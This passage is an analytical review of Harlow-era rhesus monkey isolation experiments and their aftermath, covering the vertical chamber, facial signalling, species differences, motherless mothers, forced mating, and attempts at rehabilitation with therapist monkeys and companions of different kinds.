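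These comparisons vary the amount and timing of an infant's company, but not the kind. They can therefore show that early company is a permissive cause of normal play, meaning that play fails to develop without it, but not whether it is also an instructive cause, meaning that the kind of company shapes how the infant later behaves. To test that, an experimenter would have to raise infants with different kinds of companions and compare their later behavior.

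### Why the isolation chamber was not the "pit of despair"

The name "pit of despair" belongs to the vertical chamber, a later device than the chamber used in the 1965 experiments. Popular accounts often confuse the two. Simply Psychology's *Harry Harlow Monkey Experiments in Psychology*, for example, states that Harlow raised infants in total isolation in a steel chamber that he called the "pit of despair". *Consequences of early adverse rearing experience (EARE) on development*, a review of primate rearing studies, lists the vertical chamber separately from total isolation.

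The vertical chamber was a stainless-steel trough with sides that sloped inward to a rounded bottom. McKinney and colleagues explain that the laboratory wanted a faster way to produce disturbed monkeys, since isolation took six to twelve months. Researchers kept monkeys in the trough for weeks at a time, but none from birth. The first four were 6 to 13 months old and stayed for 30 days. Afterward, they rocked, huddled and clasped themselves far more than before. Three-year-olds that spent up to 80 days there became passive and clung to one another like much younger animals.

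In another pilot study, four infants spent six weeks in vertical chambers, starting at 45 days old. They then had regular playroom sessions with age-mates, but at eleven months they still spent most of their time huddling, clasping and mouthing themselves, and they almost never approached another monkey. By contrast, infants that spent their first three months in the isolation chamber, about twice as long, recovered.

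Six weeks without company is therefore not enough to explain what happened in the trough. Its shape or the lack of room to move may have caused much of the harm, and McKinney and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know how much each contributed. Anyone who treats the two devices as equivalent will blame the absence of companions for effects that cramped confinement may have caused.

### Abilities that isolation spared

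Isolation did much less damage to learning than to social behavior. Harlow and his colleagues gave the total isolates learning tests, and these and extensive follow-up tests revealed little intellectual impairment in any group. In 1973 John Gluck, Harlow and Kenneth Schiltz reported that partial isolates matched control monkeys on all but the complex tasks.

An isolate's poor score on a learning test may reflect fear rather than a poor ability to learn. In one study of partial isolates that Stephens describes, the monkeys were so fearful and so easily upset by small changes that they had trouble responding to the tasks at all. An experimenter could easily confuse the two without first letting an isolate get used to the apparatus.

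Isolation also seemed to have little physical effect at first. The isolates grew normally during and after isolation. When researchers held monkeys in restraint chairs for two hours, isolates and controls did not differ in any stress hormone measured, although a second study gave somewhat different results. Isolates did react unusually to pain, tolerating stronger electric shocks from a drinking spout than other monkeys would. When they were also given a spout that did not shock them, they preferred it as much as the other monkeys did, so they evidently still found the shock unpleasant.

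Some physical harm appeared only much later. *Early social deprivation in nonhuman primates* examined survival in a group of rhesus monkeys, half of which had lived alone in their first year. All of them had lived in identical surroundings since then, but fewer of the deprived monkeys survived, and males were especially likely to die early.

Monkeys raised in isolation could work out which object covered a piece of food almost as well as other monkeys, but they could not join in a chase. Severe general brain damage would have harmed both learning and social behavior, so it is an unlikely explanation. The isolates had most of what they needed to form values if values depend on general intelligence alone, but hardly any chance to form or express them if values depend on dealing with other animals.

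### Reactions to pictures of monkeys

Sackett used isolation to test whether infants recognize any social signals without learning them. In a 1966 experiment, he raised newborn rhesus monkeys in isolation chambers for nine months and projected color slides into the chambers. Some slides showed monkeys of different ages threatening, playing or doing other things, and others showed no monkeys. At times the infants could also turn on the pictures themselves by touching a lever.

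The infants vocalized, explored and played most when they saw pictures of an infant monkey or a monkey making a threat. At first the threat pictures did not frighten them, but between about 80 and 120 days of age, the pictures often made them rock, huddle and show other signs of disturbance. During that period, the infants rarely touched the lever to display the threat pictures.

The infants could not have learned this fear from experience, because no monkey had ever threatened or bitten them. The fear also appeared at a particular age, after they had viewed the same pictures calmly for weeks, which suggests that it depended on maturation. Sackett concluded that rhesus monkeys have an inborn fear response to threat displays. The infants may have been reacting to something simpler than the threat itself, such as staring eyes or an open mouth, but the reaction would still be unlearned.

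Rhesus monkeys seem to be born ready to fear an angry monkey but have to learn from others to fear a snake. *Recognition of Visual Pattern Components in Squirrel Monkeys* cites experiments suggesting that both rhesus and squirrel monkeys need social experience to recognize a snake as dangerous.

Infant monkeys' inborn interest in other monkeys did not determine which companions they later preferred. Sackett and colleagues tested this by placing a monkey in a central compartment, from which it could see animals in several outer compartments and choose which to sit near. Monkeys raised alone in wire cages but handled by people during their first month preferred people to monkeys. Other results showed that later experience could override this early effect. The kind of company therefore acted as an instructive cause, meaning that it changed the content of a preference. That preference concerned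 only the type of companion and did not extend to the companion's welfare.

The slides did not protect the infants from the usual effects of isolation. According to Stephens, later reports described them as abnormal too.

### Sending and reading facial signals

Robert Miller, William Caul and Arthur Mirsky of the University of Pittsburgh tested whether monkeys raised in isolation could communicate with their faces. In their 1967 experiment, two monkeys had to cooperate to avoid an electric shock. One received a warning signal but had no lever, while the other could prevent the shock by pressing a lever but had to rely on its view of the first monkey's face to know when. Each monkey had already learned on its own to press the lever at the warning, so failure as a pair would suggest that they were not communicating.

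Total isolates from Wisconsin made little use of a normal monkey's expression when they had the lever, and their own faces gave a partner little information. The Pittsburgh group took this as support for Mason's view that isolates are socially inadequate because they never had the chance to learn communication skills. Monkeys spent up to 72 hours in restraint chairs during the procedure, and isolates may have coped with this stress worse than the others. But such stress would more easily explain a failure to respond than a failure to show alarm on the face.

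This result may be compatible with Sackett's because the tasks differ. Sackett's infants had never met another monkey, yet they reacted to pictures of a threat display, which only had to alarm them. The older isolates could not make use of a frightened face, but the monkey with the lever had to notice a change in its partner's expression, connect it with a coming shock and act in time. Monkeys may be born with a rough sensitivity to certain expressions but have to learn what those expressions predict. They cannot learn this in isolation, where no expression predicts anything. Even when Sackett's infants saw a threat picture, nothing happened to them afterward.

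Difficulty reading faces could explain much of the isolates' trouble in the playroom and later. A monkey that misses a threat will not back off in time, and if it cannot signal submission, its attacker has no reason to stop. It might also fail to notice that an infant is in distress, and so harm others without meaning to.

### Differences between macaque species

Harlow and his co-authors believed that the same basic laws govern social development in rhesus monkeys and children. Sackett later made a much closer comparison, between rhesus monkeys and pigtail macaques, one of their closest relatives. After moving to the University of Washington, he raised pigtails in total isolation and expected them to react as rhesus monkeys had, but they were less severely affected. Contact with age-mates afterwards also seemed to help pigtails but not rhesus monkeys.

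In 1981 Sackett and colleagues compared rhesus, pigtail and crab-eating macaques reared in isolation. The effects on social behavior, exploration and solitary behavior varied by species. As Stephens notes, these results cast doubt on whether isolation produces a single syndrome. If it did, and the syndrome had one cause, a species with milder problems in one of these areas should have milder problems in all of them.

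The effects of partial isolation vary by species. Pigtail, bonnet and cebus monkeys responded much as rhesus monkeys did. Crab-eating macaques developed repetitive movements, especially those isolated earliest in infancy, but marmosets did not. Researchers at the Jackson Laboratories isolated puppies of two dog breeds and found that one breed reacted more severely than the other.

Milder deprivation also affects species differently. In *Nursery- vs. Mother-Reared Baboons*, Neal, Schapiro and colleagues (2024) note that abnormal behavior in nursery-reared rhesus monkeys persists into adulthood, while in pigtail macaques it tends to fade with age. Their study of 231 captive olive baboons found only small differences in health between nursery-reared and mother-reared animals, and no difference in wounds. The nursery-reared baboons began to meet age-mates in their third week, so they were far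 less deprived than infants kept in isolation chambers. But Neal and colleagues also reviewed earlier work and concluded that baboons may withstand nursery rearing better than other primates.

The rhesus monkey, which is unusually well studied, may also be unusually vulnerable to isolation, perhaps partly because its society is quarrelsome. A result that differs between two species of macaque cannot be applied to children without separate evidence from children.

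### Four explanations of the damage

McKinney and colleagues summarize four explanations, collected by Sackett, of how isolation harms infants. The senses may deteriorate from lack of use. The parts of the nervous system that underlie social behavior may fail to mature. The infant may miss experiences it would have learned from. Or the harm may come from the shock of moving from a bare chamber to a more stimulating environment.

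The shock explanation, known as emergence trauma, comes from research on dogs. Puppies isolated for months at the Jackson Laboratories panicked when released. Some cowered or froze, and others threw violent tantrums. Extra stimulation during isolation did not prevent their later problems, and the researchers took this as a sign that release, rather than deprivation, caused them.

The evidence from monkeys is against emergence trauma as the main cause of isolates' abnormal behavior. Mitchell and Clark let isolates get used to the test apparatus before release, but the animals still behaved abnormally. McKinney and colleagues considered the theory unsupportable because such preparation brought no substantial benefit. The results from the 1965 groups also count against it. The three-month isolates suffered the worst shock on release but recovered, while the six- and twelve-month isolates had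 a less dangerous reaction at first and far worse problems later. Partial isolates became disturbed without leaving their cages.

Watching total isolates before their release would be a more direct test. Baysinger, Brandt and Mitchell (1972) attempted something similar in *Development of infant social isolate monkeys (Macaca mulatta) in their isolation environments*, comparing isolated infants with mother-reared ones during rearing. However, the isolates lived in covered wire cages, and the observers removed the covers to watch them. Each observation therefore briefly exposed the infants to the outside world and may have changed their behavior.

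Sensory deterioration is also unlikely to be the main cause. The chamber was lit, isolates later did well on learning tests that required them to see and compare objects, and Sackett's infants could tell one kind of picture from another. Partial isolates had plenty to see and hear. Subtler sensory problems remain possible, but monkeys that can do these tasks should be able to see another monkey approaching to play.

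The idea that isolates' nervous systems fail to mature would fit the importance of the first six months. It is harder to reconcile with Sackett's finding that infants without any companions came to fear threat displays on a regular schedule, so at least one social response matures by itself. In 1975, McKinney and colleagues could find almost no biological data on isolates. Neal and colleagues note that researchers have since linked early isolation to changes in brain structure and in sensitivity to dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. Such changes could cause the isolates' behavior, but they could also result from it, since years of rocking and self-biting could affect the brain.

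The Wisconsin group came to favor the view that isolates behave abnormally because they missed the chance to learn social skills. This explains why isolates cannot read facial expressions, why they pick fights they cannot win, and why six-month isolates slowly began to play once they could practice with each other. But if isolates lacked only practice, they should have caught up once they got it, and many did not, even after months of contact with normal monkeys.

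Sackett suggested in 1970 that isolates may have social difficulties because they spent their early lives rocking, clasping and sucking themselves and cannot stop when another monkey approaches. Later tests by Gluck and Sackett confirmed that isolates have trouble suppressing a learned response. On this account, an isolated infant misses what other monkeys would have taught it and also develops habits that prevent it from learning those lessons later. A normal age-mate that attacks a huddling isolate makes this worse, so an isolate's chances of recovery would depend heavily on which companions it met first.

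## Sexual and maternal behavior of isolated monkeys as adults

When Harlow's isolates reached sexual maturity, most could not mate normally, and many of the females that did have infants ignored or attacked them.

### Mating

Mason (1960), in *The effects of social restriction on the behavior of rhesus monkeys*, compared the adolescent partial isolates described earlier with wild-born monkeys by observing them in pairs. Pairs of isolates fought more often and for longer than wild-born pairs, and they groomed each other less. The isolated males were also poor at mounting, often facing the wrong way and moving with poor coordination. A normal male approaches from behind, holds the female's hips with his hands and grips her hind legs with his feet, so that she carries his weight.

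When two isolated monkeys fail to mate, either could be responsible. Mason therefore also tested isolated and wild-born males with the same socially experienced females, and the isolated males still performed worse.

Later researchers saw similar errors in monkeys reared under several kinds of deprivation. According to *Consequences of early adverse rearing experience (EARE) on development*, males thrust against a partner's head or side, or lay on top of her. Females did not stand still on all fours with their hindquarters toward the male, or they turned around when he mounted.

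The males seem to have lacked skill more than desire, since those that thrust against a female's side were trying to mate. Wallen (2001), in *Sex and Context*, explains why monkeys can have the desire without the skill. In most mammals, sex hormones control whether an animal is physically able to mate, but in monkeys and apes they mainly affect how much it wants to. Young rhesus males start mounting other infants in their first three months, when they produce little or no testosterone, and continue throughout their juvenile years. A male that spends those years alone can therefore reach puberty with a normal sex drive but no practice at mounting.

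It is harder to tell what was wrong with the females. Harlow and Suomi describe them as apathetic or stubbornly uncooperative, even with eager and experienced males. They may have had little desire to mate, or they may have feared being touched. Fear of rival females probably does not explain their refusals. Wallen reports that a male and female alone in a small cage mate on every day of her cycle, whereas females that share one male in a larger group mate only around their fertile period, because other females attack those that associate with him. A female isolate that refused a male in a laboratory cage therefore did so in the setting where mating carries the least social risk.

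Practice with age-mates affected how well males later mounted. *Consequences of early adverse rearing experience* reports that males who had access to age-mates for half an hour a day rarely or never used the normal foot clasp, while males with 24-hour access used it regularly. In the Harlows' earlier work, twenty minutes of daily play had been enough for surrogate-reared infants to play almost normally. Normal mounting apparently takes much more practice than normal play, although the two results come from different studies.

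The sex of an infant's companions also affected its later sexual behavior. Males raised only with males used the foot clasp less than males raised in mixed groups, and more often presented their hindquarters as females do. Females raised only with females mounted more and presented less than females from mixed groups. All of these monkeys had company, so the difference must come from the kind of company, which makes early company an instructive cause of sexual behavior. This effect on mating roles provides little evidence about whether company also shapes a monkey's concern for others.

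Experience may also shape which partners a male prefers. Wallen observed 19 males living in large social groups, first at one and a half years old and again at three and a half. As juveniles, they mounted males and females about equally. At three and a half, they mounted five times as often, and almost all of the additional mounts were of females. The 11 males that observers saw ejaculate with a female changed the most, directing more than 95% of their mounts at females. The other eight still mounted males and females about equally.

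Sexual experience predicted this change better than testosterone did. Five males had the pubertal rise in testosterone but showed no increased interest in females, while one male showed increased interest without the rise. Wallen proposes that testosterone makes a male more likely to gain sexual experience with females, and that this experience produces the preference. The observations would also fit if males that already preferred females succeeded with them sooner. But if Wallen is right, an isolate's lack of skill could also affect its preference, because a male that cannot mount properly never has the experience that would produce the usual one.

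### Aggression

Isolates were also dangerous to put with other monkeys, and as juveniles some had attacked even large adult males. Those isolated for twelve months had only threatened to attack. Mitchell's group took this to mean that the longer isolation had suppressed or delayed aggression. An experimenter could easily mistake the lack of fighting for a sign that the twelve-month isolates were less disturbed than the six-month isolates.

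Some isolates also attacked themselves, but this behavior could still change in adulthood. *Effects of adult social experience on patterns of reproductive activity* (Missakian, 1972) describes three severely disturbed males raised in single cages. After they joined a group of rhesus monkeys as adults, two of the three attacked themselves less and made fewer repetitive movements. The study had only three males and no comparison group, so it shows that improvement was possible but not how common it would be.

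Grown isolates readily attack newborns, which makes their behavior as mothers harder to interpret. If an isolate will attack any newborn, her attack on her own infant need not mean that she lacks a specifically maternal feeling. The infant may simply be the nearest small, unfamiliar animal, and one that keeps trying to grab hold of a monkey unused to touch.

### The first motherless mothers

Harlow's laboratory used the term "motherless mothers" for females that had grown up without a mother and later had infants. *Maternal Behavior of Socially Deprived Rhesus Monkeys* (Seay, Alexander and Harlow, 1964) compared four of them with four wild-born mothers and described five further cases. Only two of the nine motherless mothers cared for their infants adequately, and both had had some social experience early in life. Among the rest, some were indifferent to their infants and others were violent.

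Those two cases were an early hint that another monkey's company could partly make up for a missing mother, but two females out of nine are too few to establish it. They might have turned out well for other reasons.

The infants of the inadequate mothers appeared to develop normally, which surprised the experimenters. They had age-mates to play with, which may have protected them. If so, a young monkey can learn to get along with others even when its mother treats it badly.

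A larger study, *Effects of social deprivation on maternal behavior of rhesus monkeys* (Arling and Harlow, 1967), soon cast doubt on this encouraging result. Arling and Harlow watched the infants for longer and balanced the number of males and females in each group. The mothers again gave clearly poorer basic care than wild-born mothers. This time, however, their infants played less, showed less sexual behavior and were much more aggressive toward age-mates than the infants of wild-born mothers. They also fared worse than the infants in the 1964 study.

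Young males play more roughly than young females, so a group with more males could look more aggressive regardless of how its mothers behaved. The 1967 comparison, which balanced the sexes, is therefore better evidence. It suggests that bad mothering did some harm even to infants with playmates, but it cannot show how. A mother that hits her infant sets an example of violence, but she also frightens it and deprives it of comfort, and she may have passed on an aggressive temperament.

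### How the females became pregnant

Many of the isolated females refused to mate, so the laboratory forced some of them, using an apparatus that held a female in place while a male mated with her and kept her from escaping. Harlow and Suomi wrote only that they had used "methods dark, dismal, and devious" over a period of years, but Harlow elsewhere called the apparatus a "rape rack".

Forced mating seriously weakens the comparison with wild-born mothers, which mated without restraint. Experimenters tied down a female that had never touched another monkey so that a male could mount her, and she gave birth about five and a half months later. If she then attacked her infant, the cause could be her isolation, the forced mating, or both. The experiments cannot separate these causes because they had no group of normally reared females that became pregnant in the same way.

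Forced impregnation also changed which females became mothers. Had the laboratory waited for willing females, it would have bred mainly from the least disturbed isolates, and their mothering would probably have looked better. Impregnating the others showed the effects of isolation more fully, but it also produced many mothers that would never have had an infant in ordinary circumstances. The proportion of motherless mothers that were abusive therefore depends partly on how far the laboratory went to make reluctant females pregnant.

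Later studies avoid this problem by following females that breed in social groups. *Multigenerational Social Housing and Group-Rearing Enhance Female Reproductive Success* compares peer-reared and group-reared females living in groups of several generations. The two gave birth equally often, but fewer of the peer-reared females' infants survived. Poor mothering, more frequent kidnapping by other females, or abandonment may explain the difference. A female's upbringing therefore affected her infants' survival even when nobody had forced her to mate, although these females were far less deprived than Harlow's isolates.

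### Improvement with later infants

Some motherless mothers began to treat their first infant better while still raising it. Harlow and Suomi describe infants that struggled day after day to reach their mother's breast, clinging to her back when she pushed them away. Several mothers killed their infants, but the others gradually became less brutal and indifferent. From the fourth month onward, mothers whose infants had gained close contact punished them less and allowed them more nipple contact than normal mothers did.

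Weaning normally begins at about this age, and a normal mother is already pushing her infant away. A mother that never refuses the nipple may be failing to wean her infant, so this behavior does not mean that these mothers had become better than normal ones.

Reports from Wisconsin seem to conflict on how inadequate mothers treated their later infants. In 1964, Seay and colleagues described three such mothers that cared normally for their second infants. Seven years later, Harlow and Suomi wrote that most of the mothers that had abused or ignored their first infants went on to neglect, abuse or kill later ones.

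Most of the disagreement disappears because Harlow and Suomi's statement covers only mothers that abused or ignored their first infant throughout a set six-month period. They report that mothers that gave in to their first infant's persistence were adequate or good with later infants. The three mothers from 1964 may have given in before the six months ended, or they may have been exceptions, since Harlow and Suomi wrote "most" rather than "all".

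Ruppenthal, Arling and colleagues (1976) reviewed ten years of births to females raised without mothers in *A 10-Year Perspective of Motherless-Mother Monkey Behavior*. Females that had grown up with age-mates were more often adequate mothers than females that had grown up alone. Motherless mothers generally treated later infants better than their first, although some remained abusive. This larger record supports the hint from the two adequate mothers of 1964, and it contradicts the popular claim that isolated females could never become good mothers.

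Harlow and Suomi thought that the first infants had acted as accidental therapists. Alternatively, the mothers that gave in to their first infants may have already been less disturbed and would have cared well for a second infant anyway. To test this, an experimenter would have to randomly choose which mothers kept their first infant and which had it removed, then compare how the two groups treated their next infant.

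Ordinary monkeys also become better mothers after their first infant. *Risk Factors for Infant Abuse and Neglect in Group-Living Rhesus Monkeys* draws on 29 years of records from a large population. Neglect occurred mostly among first-time mothers, who did not repeat it with later infants. Abuse, however, recurred with successive infants and was concentrated in 8 of 57 families. Some of the improvement among motherless mothers may therefore be the usual effect of having had an infant before, particularly in those that had been indifferent rather than violent. The abuse in this group-living population also shows that a female can mistreat her infants without having grown up in isolation. Cross-fostering experiments can test whether abuse runs in families through inheritance or through upbringing.

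The mothers that changed are the most relevant of the isolates to how values form, because their behavior directly affected another animal's welfare. They had lacked normal company in infancy, yet as adults they came to nurse and tolerate an infant. If this reflects a new preference, early company is not strictly necessary for such a preference to form. Company still played a part, since the change followed months of contact with a persistent infant.

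It is also possible that the mothers merely got used to being clung to and stopped resisting. Their good treatment of later infants is somewhat against this, since a mother that had grown used to only one infant should have rejected the next. But she might have become used to infants in general. An observer would expect nursing and holding both from a mother that cares about her infant and from one that no longer fears it.

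Whatever changed in these mothers did not extend to the rest of their social lives. Harlow and Suomi reported that their sexual behavior stayed inappropriate and ineffective. Contact with an infant can get a mother used to closeness, but it gives her no practice at mating. This limit later mattered to researchers who tried to treat adult isolates by housing them with infants.

### Watching other mothers

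Not every laboratory found such severe problems. Meier (1965) studied 14 rhesus monkeys raised in what he called relative social isolation. All four males mated in the normal position, and three fathered offspring. All ten females were able to conceive, and the five that Meier allowed to give birth naturally at term reacted normally to their infants.

Meier suggested that his monkeys did better because they could see and hear others while growing up. But the partial isolates at Wisconsin could also see and hear other monkeys, and they still mated badly, so this cannot be the whole explanation. The two laboratories may have differed in what the monkeys could see, how they were handled or how experimenters introduced them to partners. Meier's results show that growing up without touching other monkeys does not always ruin mating and mothering.

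Seeing mothers care for infants may do a good deal to prepare a young female to care for her own. *Adequate mothering by partially isolated rhesus monkeys after observation of maternal care* describes 13 females that stayed with their mothers for about four months and then lived in single cages, where all of them could see other monkeys. Those that never saw a mother caring for an infant neglected their own firstborn, while those that could watch mothers with infants in other cages accepted theirs but at first held them in odd positions. Only females that had spent two or three years in a natural group both accepted their infants and held them normally.

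Accepting an infant and holding it properly seem to depend on different experiences. A female could learn to accept an infant by watching from another cage, but to hold one properly she needed to have lived in a group, where she had probably carried younger monkeys. The groups were small, and all the females had spent their first months with a mother, so the result may not apply to monkeys isolated from birth.

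This is also some of the best evidence that the example of others, one part of social scaffolding, affects how a monkey treats another. The females that watched mothers did not practice on infants, and no other monkey corrected them. They may have learned from watching that infants are to be cared for. More simply, they may have become familiar with the sight and sound of infants and so were less afraid of their own. An experimenter could test this by letting some females watch infants without mothers. If those females also accepted their firstborn, familiarity would be enough to explain the result.

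## Attempts to reverse the effects of isolation

Harlow and his colleagues hoped that their disturbed, isolated monkeys could serve as a model of human mental illness, so they looked for ways to treat them. The treatments also directly tested the idea of a critical period, which in its strict form implies that nothing done afterwards should restore normal behavior.

### Treatments that failed or only partly worked

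In some early attempts, researchers tried to prepare isolates for social contact before it began. Pratt, a doctoral student at Wisconsin, showed them slides of other monkeys during isolation, and Mitchell and Clark let them get used to the test apparatus. Neither method helped much.

Sackett tried to train isolates to approach other monkeys by putting each one on an electrified floor, where it could escape the shock only by jumping onto a small platform that another monkey already occupied. The isolates learned to do this. But Chamove's doctoral thesis, *Development of Dominance and Aggression in Macaques*, which reviews the early treatments, reports that their contact with other monkeys in the playroom did not reliably improve. Learning to avoid a shock gave them no reason to approach a monkey when the floor was safe.

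In an earlier attempt, Harlow's group moved 18 partial isolates, three to four years old, to a monkey island at a zoo for two months, with only one another for company. Stephens reports that they fought severely at first. Two females were injured and had to return to the laboratory, and one male drowned. Others formed friendships and groomed each other, but they did not mate normally, even after the staff added an experienced and patient male. Once the group returned to the laboratory, the friendly contacts stopped and the fighting increased.

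Age-mates had not helped much either. Six-month isolates eventually played a little with each other, and twelve-month isolates hardly played at all. However, Chamove points out that the twelve-month isolates never met normal monkeys in these tests, because their "control" companions had also spent a year in partial isolation. The companions' behavior also varied with the isolates they met. Four that met the fearful twelve-month isolates approached other monkeys more and more often and were very aggressive, while four that met violent late isolates rarely approached anyone and showed a great deal of disturbance behavior. The twelve-month isolates' failure to improve is therefore weak evidence that normal companions could not have helped them.

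Heated cloth surrogates helped more. Harlow and Suomi gave one to each of four six-month isolates, two weeks after they left their chambers. Within days the isolates were touching the surrogates more often and for longer, and their disturbance behavior declined. Two weeks later the experimenters housed the isolates in pairs, and they began to play and explore almost at once. The isolates that met normal age-mates had taken until the fifth month to play with each other, though attacks by the age-mates may have held them back. The surrogate group soon stopped improving. Six months later its play was still clumsy, and some disturbance behavior remained.

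McKinney and colleagues describe a pilot study in which four monkeys received chlorpromazine, an antipsychotic drug, daily from the age of two and a half. The monkeys had spent their first year in partial isolation, and experimenters had also immobilized them or made them watch others being immobilized. Within four to eight weeks of starting the drug, they huddled, clasped and mouthed themselves much less, and some of them occasionally played with or explored another monkey. McKinney and colleagues could not tell whether the drug worked as an antipsychotic or made the monkeys less afraid of each other. Improving the cage has more limited effects. *Consequences of early adverse rearing experience* reports that enrichment devices reduce only the less severe kinds of abnormal behavior.

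### The therapist experiment

Harlow and Suomi reasoned that a monkey raised in isolation needed a companion that would touch it and play with it but not attack it. A normally developing infant of three or four months seemed ideal because it still clings, is just starting to play, and is too small to bully an older monkey.

The therapist monkeys were four females, three months old when treatment began. The staff had taken them from their mothers at birth, kept them in the nursery for 30 days, and then housed them with cloth surrogates. They also spent two hours a day with one another, in pairs or all together. The patients were four males that had spent their first six months in total isolation.

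The experimenters moved all eight monkeys into cages with four compartments, one monkey to each. After two weeks of baseline observation, each isolate began to meet the therapist in the next compartment for two hours a day, three days a week. A month later the experimenters added playroom sessions, in which two isolates met two therapists. Over the next 20 weeks they held more playroom sessions and fewer cage sessions. McKinney and colleagues give the schedule as three days a week in pairs and two in groups of four, so an isolate had company for only about ten hours a week.

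At first the isolates huddled in a corner, and the therapist monkeys came over and clung to them. In the cages, the isolates were clinging back within a week and playing with the therapists within two weeks. Both took longer in the playroom. Play took a month there according to both reports, but Harlow and Suomi give a month for clinging, while McKinney and colleagues give two weeks.

Rocking and repetitive movements fell to near-normal levels by the fourth month of treatment. Self-clasping and huddling took about six months. When the isolates were a year old, they explored, moved about and played so much that they were "scarcely distinguishable from the normal therapists." They did slightly better in the familiar cages than in the playroom. In the playroom, physical contact recovered completely, but play did not quite. The therapists began to clasp themselves a little more, and may have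 picked this up from the isolates, but their social behavior did not otherwise suffer.

*Monkey Psychiatrists*, an article that presented the results to psychiatrists, reported that within six months the isolated monkeys played and behaved socially as normal for their age. *Potential resilience treatments for orangutans (Pongo spp.)*, a review of ways to help apes rescued from illegal trade, also treats the experiment as a successful reversal, and suggests that badly affected orangutans might benefit from living with others that are coping better.

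The orangutan review describes the therapists as normally reared, but none of them had grown up with a mother. They were also female and three months younger than the isolates. By the end of the experiment, the year-old male isolates played about as much as these nine-month-old females, which had been raised with surrogates and age-mates. This does not show that the isolates played as much as year-old males from an ordinary group.

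With only four monkeys in each group, the experiment could also easily have missed a real difference. Eight ranked scores can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, and every member of one group outranks every member of the other in only two of them. If the groups do not really differ, the probability of that result is 2/70, or about 3%. If one pair of neighboring scores is swapped between the groups, the probability of a result at least that extreme is 4/70, or nearly 6%. A deficit that left even one isolate scoring above one therapist would not be significant at the usual 5% level in a test based on ranks.

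Chamove also points out that Harlow and Suomi had no untreated isolates for comparison. Some of the improvement might have come with age. But isolates that met normal age-mates for eight months, and those that had surrogates and then each other for six months, improved far less at similar ages, so spontaneous recovery is unlikely to explain most of the change. There is good evidence that therapist monkeys helped a great deal, but much weaker evidence that they restored the isolates completely.

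### Touch first, complex play later

Harlow and Suomi explained the partial success of earlier attempts by what each companion had offered. Normal age-mates could play in complex ways, but they attacked the isolates, which never learned to accept touch. Cloth surrogates taught the isolates to accept touch but nothing more. Infants that had clung to their motherless mothers had the same limited effect, improving the mothers' care of infants but not their sexual behavior. A three-month-old therapist offered touch first, and its play grew more complex as it got older, so the isolate could learn each step along with it.

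The isolates clung before they played, which fits this account. But the therapists also clung before they played, as monkeys of their age do. The isolates may have responded to whatever a therapist was doing at the time, without needing to accept touch before they could play. Testing whether accepting touch must come first would require giving some isolates a companion that played from the start but seldom clung.

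The evidence from motherless mothers is also weaker than Harlow and Suomi suggested. According to Chamove, Arling found in 1972 that any improvement in how inadequate mothers treated their second infants could be explained by the mothers' greater age. If so, their first infants had not acted as therapists.

Trials with older companions support the idea that a therapist must actively seek contact. In *Pairing preadolescents with infants (Macaca mulatta)*, Brandt and Mitchell (1973) paired young isolates and normal infants with preadolescent monkeys. The older monkeys directed more social behavior at the normal infants than at the isolates. An isolate that huddles in a corner gives an older monkey little reason to approach, whereas a three-month-old will cling to the isolate anyway. According to Stephens, the same research group later concluded that such pairings had helped some of the isolates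 but had produced little lasting benefit.

### Males that learned to play among females

The therapists were all female and the isolates all male only because the laboratory had few animals available. Young male rhesus monkeys usually wrestle, roll about and pretend to bite, while young females mostly chase each other, swapping roles and touching little. Although the therapists played in the female way, the isolates played mainly in the male way in the last playroom sessions.

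The isolates could not have copied this rough style from their therapists. Two isolates took part in each playroom session, so a male that started to wrestle would have had a willing partner, but neither had grown up seeing other males wrestle. The style probably came from a difference between the sexes that does not depend on imitation, and being with other monkeys only allowed it to appear.

Company therefore seems to have been a permissive cause of the males' style of play. They did not play until they had companions, but the companions did not determine how they played. Companions did affect how the males mated, since males raised only with males later mounted less normally than males from mixed groups. The same upbringing can evidently shape the form of one social behavior while only allowing another to occur.

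Harlow and Suomi concluded only that imitating the therapists could not by itself explain how the isolates played. They still thought that isolates recovered largely by imitating younger animals as those animals developed. That may be true of chasing, which the therapists did often. A further test would be to give isolated females male therapists and see whether the females came to chase or to wrestle. Without that test, the argument depends on four males and on observers who could probably tell which animals were male.

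Rough play also requires restraint, because males that wrestle and pretend to bite seldom injure each other. Untreated isolates had beaten juveniles brutally, so this restraint is a considerable change. An observer who records only play cannot tell whether a male holds back because he prefers not to hurt his partner or because a hurt partner stops playing.

### Infants, age-mates and other isolates as companions

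Chamove compared different kinds of companion in one experiment with 36 rhesus monkeys. Twelve were partial isolates that had lived alone in wire cages for nine months, 12 were nine-month-olds with plenty of social experience, and 12 were three-month-olds with none. He divided each set of 12 into three groups of four and paired each group with a different kind of companion to see how both the isolates and their companions changed.

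The pairs spent four hours a day together in their small home cages for 20 weeks. Once a week, Chamove tested the monkeys in a playroom. For the first ten weeks, two monkeys from one background met their two regular companions there. For the last ten weeks, each monkey met only others from its own background, which let Chamove see whether an isolate behaved differently without its usual companion.

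Isolates paired with experienced age-mates played the most. Those paired with infants were the least hostile in the second half of testing. Isolates paired with other isolates did worst. They became more fearful and hostile, played less, and often came out of their daily sessions with bruises and injured fingers and tails. This may help explain why the zoo island failed, since the partial isolates there also had mostly one another for company.

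Chamove's age-mates did better than his infants, which is surprising given Harlow and Suomi's reasons for choosing younger therapists. Differences between the studies may explain this. Chamove's infants had no social experience and met only their partners, whereas Harlow and Suomi's therapists played with each other throughout. His age-mates were also experienced and fairly gentle, and his isolates had been less completely deprived. A good therapist may need both to be gentle and to know how to play, and a younger monkey is more likely to be gentle but will not necessarily know how to play.

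The isolates had a lasting effect on their companions. Infants paired with isolates became more hostile than other infants and played with each other less, even in sessions where no isolate was present. Experienced monkeys paired with isolates also remained more hostile than those with other partners. All these infants had company, so the difference shows that the kind of companion they had early on affected how aggressive they became. Each group had only four infants, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

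Isolates paired with infants became less aggressive than those paired with experienced age-mates. A simple learning theory of aggression predicts the reverse, because an infant that gives way rewards an isolate for attacking, while an experienced age-mate punishes it. The isolates were hostile to the infants at first but seemed to lose interest when the infants did not resist. None of the infants was injured, though they cried for long periods.

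Chamove concluded that strong emotions interfere with partial isolates' social behavior, and that this explains their difficulties better than a failure to learn skills during a critical period. On this view, an isolate plays once it is less afraid. But the experienced age-mates both reduced fear and gave isolates someone skilled to practice with, so the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. The surrogate experiment favors a combination of the two. Isolates given a surrogate, which could calm them but not teach them anything, soon began to play but never played well.

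### Longer isolation and lasting recovery

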